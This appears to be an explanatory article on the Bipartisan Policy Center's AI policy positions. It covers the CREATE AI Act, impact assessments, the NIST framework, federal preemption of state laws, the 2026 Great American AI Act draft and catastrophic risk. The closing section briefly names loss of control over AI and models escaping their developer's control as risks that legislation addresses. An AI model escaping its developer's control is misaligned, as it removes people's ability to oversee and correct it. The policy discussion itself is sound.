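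Members of both chambers first introduced the bill in July 2023. A Senate committee approved it, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Don Beyer reintroduced it in the House on 26 March 2025, according to congress.wiki's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced it in the Senate on 29 April 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. It had not passed by 1 July 2026, when an opinion article in Fortune (2026) urged Congress to act. This Congress ends in early January 2027.

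BPC has not been prominent in the campaign for the bill. The only easily found mention of the NAIRR by name in its publications is in the explainer on AI and work, where BPC summarised experts' opinion that the programme "should be nurtured". In its response to the Senate roadmap, BPC praised the Energy Department's supercomputers but did not name the NAIRR.

Other organisations have argued for the bill directly, including Stanford HAI in *We Must Pass the Create AI Act* (2023) and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, in *A Potential Force Multiplier for AI Research Investments*. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access* lists six supporters of the 2026 Senate bill, including Indiana University and two technology trade associations. BPC is not on the list, but it may still support the bill.

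Heinrich, who worked to establish the task force, credits the National Security Commission on AI with recommending the NAIRR and Stanford with developing the idea. BPC recommended a similar resource in 2020, before Congress created the task force, but it credited Stanford with the proposal, so it is better described as an early supporter of the idea than as its source.

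## Rules for AI and the overriding of state laws

BPC's advice on AI rules has changed more than its advice on jobs. In 2020 it favoured voluntary standards, and by 2023 it was also asking Congress for binding law. It wanted the law to be more consistent across states, so it joined the debate over preemption.

### Impact assessments

The experts who worked on the 2020 strategy disagreed most about impact assessments, which are documented reviews of what an AI system may do to the people it affects. They could not agree on what a review should look like or how precisely it should deal with bias. In 2022 the Bipartisan Policy Center held four meetings on these assessments with people from universities, civil society, government and industry. *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments* lists the points the participants agreed on.

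The panelists preferred NIST's approach of testing a voluntary framework with companies and others before anyone considered binding rules. The European Union, by contrast, had proposed an AI Act that, according to BPC, could make companies hand their source code to regulators.

The other five points concern how to do an assessment. Companies should keep it up to date as the system changes. BPC gave the example of a credit card company accused of giving a husband a higher limit than his wife. If the company recorded its decisions along the way, it can look for the one that went wrong. Companies should also measure more than accuracy. For example, a health company that uses patients' past spending to predict who needs extra care might overlook people of colour who spend less than their health would warrant. Assessments should vary with how the system is used, involve people from outside computer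 science, and start with the training data, before the system is built.

Academics pressed hardest for protecting civil rights, while industry wanted regulators to think through auditing and certification before making binding rules. Civil society panelists did not want the assessments to expose companies to more liability. Staff will probably write more candidly about a system's faults if nobody can use the document against their employer. But someone who was wrongly refused a loan may need that document to prove discrimination, and BPC did not say how to resolve this conflict.

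### Advice on the NIST framework

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) sent NIST three comment letters while the agency was writing its AI Risk Management Framework. In the first, *Response to NIST RFI on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* (2021), BPC wanted health care, lending, criminal justice and housing treated differently from low-risk areas. It said companies could accept some risks as long as they were open about how they had judged them.

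BPC also pointed out that many measures of fairness are incompatible, so two people can study the same data and disagree about whether a system is fair. A lender, for example, may not be able to approve two groups at the same rate while holding every applicant to the same credit standard. BPC wanted NIST to advise on which measure suits which use.

In its second letter, BPC raised the more basic problem that, because the framework is voluntary, companies "need more substantial incentives" to adopt it alongside their own procedures. BPC had already suggested an incentive for federal agencies: the grades Congress gives them each year for managing technology could cover their use of the framework. Private companies don't receive such grades. BPC still supported the finished framework and thought it largely achieved both accountability and innovation.

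### The 2023 proposal for binding law

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) claimed some credit for H.Res. 1250 in its June 2023 letter, *AI Accountability Policy RFC*. It sent the letter to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had asked how to hold the makers and users of AI accountable.

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2023) wrote that experts from several sectors now wanted legislation sooner because so many people had begun using generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It supported this with links to sources including a report from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's AI commission and a Senate hearing.

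Under its proposal, Congress would pass broad requirements to protect civil rights and "fundamental American values", and federal agencies would write the detailed regulations. Companies could then follow international standards or a framework such as NIST's to help them comply and prove that they had. This partly answers the objection about incentives, since companies have a reason to follow a voluntary framework if it helps them show that they obeyed the law. The balance between binding and voluntary rules would depend on how the AI was used.

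BPC also asked for a federal privacy law, partly to make developers obtain their training data properly. It warned that limits on data could make bias harder to find. A lender that is not allowed to hold information about race, for instance, will struggle to check whether its software treats applicants of different races equally.

The recommendations on AI governance leave open what the penalties would be and whether people harmed by an AI system could sue. Democrats and Republicans often disagree on those questions, so BPC described how a law would be structured but not the compromise needed to pass it.

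### High-risk, high-reward uses

BPC wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, but not so strict that they would prohibit risky uses with large benefits, which it called "high-risk, high-reward".

Software that looks for cancer in MRI scans would probably qualify. BPC described such a system to NIST in 2021 to show that different errors have different consequences. A false alarm leads to unnecessary and expensive procedures, while a missed cancer delays treatment. The software could also find cancers that doctors would have missed. A regulator following BPC's approach might make the developer test the software in hospitals, publish how often it makes each error and keep monitoring it. But the regulator would not require the software to catch every cancer, because no product could meet that standard and patients would lose the benefit.

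BPC acknowledged that it was an "open question" which American uses belonged in the category. The answer matters because the label would protect a use from the strictest rules. With cancer scans, the patient bears the risk and also gets much of the reward, but with software that screens job applicants, the employer saves time while a wrongly rejected applicant suffers from the mistake. A regulator who only added up risks and rewards could miss that difference.

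### The case against a patchwork of state laws

In 2021 BPC told NIST that states should adopt federal standards because data crosses state lines easily. Its 2023 letter listed state and local laws that were already creating a patchwork of rules. New York City required bias audits of some hiring tools. Illinois regulated the use of AI on video of job interviews, and Maryland had a similar law on face recognition. Colorado restricted algorithms in insurance, and California required some online businesses to assess whether their algorithms could harm children.

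A company that sold software for analysing video interviews might have had to follow the rules of Illinois, Maryland and New York City for a single product. BPC argued that such differences confuse developers, regulators and the public. They can also discourage innovation if no single design satisfies every law, and they make it harder for authorities in different places to pursue a case together.

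The list as a whole is weaker evidence, because an insurance rule in Colorado and a hiring rule in New York City cover different products, and few companies would have trouble reconciling them. BPC's own plan to fit rules to each use would also produce many sets of rules, although they would apply nationwide.

BPC proposed clearer and more consistent law across the country, but its argument about the patchwork of state laws did not specify that Congress should override them. Congress could also set a standard that states chose to copy, an approach BPC had suggested to NIST.

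### The 2025 moratorium and BPC's condition

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. A five-year compromise in the Senate failed to gain support, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, quotes one of the objections, from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. She said Congress could not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. The think tank also explains that the moratorium was unusual because, unlike ordinary preemption, a moratorium can pause state law without replacing it.

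In late 2025, BPC discussed the vote in its article *Eight Considerations to Shape the Future of AI Governance*, part of which appears in the Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Policy Center notes*. The first consideration is that preemption debates "will hinge on federal standards". BPC wrote that many senators had objected to "preemption without replacement" as well as to the length of the moratorium.

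This is a prediction about what Congress will accept, and BPC could make it without deciding whether preemption is a good idea. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus on the same point, that Congress should not preempt state AI laws without a national framework. It calls this consensus "deviously simple" because it left open what the framework should contain. BPC's condition has the same flaw, since even a weak federal standard would technically satisfy it.

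### How the 2026 draft compares

BPC does not appear to have compared the moratorium with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, but the two differ under BPC's condition. The moratorium clearly fails that condition because it would have blocked state rules for ten years without a federal standard to replace them.

Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and two more members from each party released the 269-page draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. This preemption would end three years after the bill became law, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. States could still regulate how people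 use AI, and their general laws would continue to apply. The draft would also establish the NAIRR in law.

Companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks and hire a licensed private auditor. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The summary gives an end date for the preemption but none for these duties.

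On the safety of advanced models, the draft therefore meets BPC's condition. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that the draft would turn into national standards. State attorneys general could help enforce those standards.

On other subjects, the draft would put less in place of the state laws it overrides. California requires AI developers of every size to publish a summary of their training data. The draft would override that law and focus reporting on the largest developers, leaving small ones without an equivalent duty. It would also override part of a California law that requires AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. NIST would write voluntary standards instead, but BPC's earlier objection that companies need a reason to adopt such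 standards applies here too.

The draft would also leave most of the 2023 patchwork of laws in place. It would let states regulate how AI is used, and the laws BPC listed on hiring, interviews and insurance are of that kind.

### The arguments for preemption and for state authority

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains a large model once and releases it everywhere, and can't realistically train a separate version for each state. If California sets a strict rule on training, people in Texas get a model shaped by that rule without having voted for anyone who wrote it. The White House takes a similar view, describing AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security (quoted in *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2026).

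Another argument for preemption is that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this argument from experience with other digital technologies. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) supports temporarily preempting certain state laws while the country develops a lasting framework. Those laws would be preempted before the lasting federal standard was ready, which reverses the order in BPC's condition.

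The case for state authority rests largely on Congress's failure to pass laws. BPC asked for a federal privacy law in 2020 and 2023, and Blackburn was still waiting for one in 2025. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" for times when Congress stalls. Roll Call reported his objection that the draft would turn existing state protections into a national ceiling. States could not then respond to new dangers in how companies develop models until the three years ended.

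States also wrote the safety rules that the draft borrows. California and New York enacted theirs later in 2025, after the Senate rejected the moratorium. If the moratorium had passed, those states probably could not have enforced their rules, and Congress would have had less experience to draw on.

Preemption makes most sense for training, which a company does once for the whole country. It makes less sense for uses of AI, because an employer can follow Illinois's rules in Illinois without changing what it does elsewhere. The draft roughly follows this division, but some laws are hard to classify. California's watermarking rule concerns what a model produces after release, yet Trahan's office counts it among the laws on development. Courts would have to decide other cases like this, and companies could spend much of the three years waiting for rulings.

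The dispute crosses party lines. *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the administration's proposal conflicted with laws in both Democratic and Republican states. The dispute remained unsettled in December 2026, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate gave competing views at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

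### BPC's comments on White House plans and recent bills

BPC sent the White House recommendations for the AI Action Plan and later examined the plan in a series called "From Vision to Action", according to its late-2025 article. The article's introduction does not repeat the recommendations.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. In 2021, BPC wanted the framework to encourage companies to involve more people of different races and genders in developing AI. The instruction also shows that a new administration can have voluntary frameworks rewritten without asking Congress, which is a weakness of such frameworks.

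In March 2026 the White House published a separate framework for legislation. Steptoe's *White House releases national AI policy framework* traces it to an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025. In the framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to let states keep their authority over matters such as zoning and their own purchasing. The framework would also protect developers from some lawsuits and avoid creating a new regulatory agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* suggests that the White House may have put child safety first to make overriding state laws easier to accept.

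No BPC comment is easy to find on this framework, the Great American AI Act or the other bills on advanced AI before Congress in 2026. One of them, the AI Risk Evaluation Act from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release. The Fortune opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned that a fight over preemption could block legislation the country needed anyway. BPC may have advised members of Congress privately, and the lack of public comment does not show which bills it would support.

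### Catastrophic risk

The Great American AI Act draft deals at length with catastrophic risk, which BPC's advice on AI rules barely covers. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. Trahan's office lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI among the examples. LawAI notes that the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, $100 million a year and a role close to that of a regulator.

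BPC's letters to NIST and NTIA and its 2022 article on impact assessments are mostly about bias, privacy and safety in particular uses, such as lending and health care. Its 2023 recommendations on AI governance do not mention models that could help someone make a biological weapon or escape their developer's control. BPC came closest to discussing such risks in its 2020 national security paper, which proposed AI safety talks with China and Russia.

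Rules fitted to each use are also poorly suited to these dangers. The same general-purpose model can help one person with homework and another with a cyberattack, so a regulator can't judge it by one intended use. Some dangers could arise before release, while the developer's own staff are using the model, and the draft's safety plans would have to cover that period. BPC's panelists wanted assessments to begin well before deployment. That would still help here, but developers would have to assess the model's capabilities as well as customers' planned uses.
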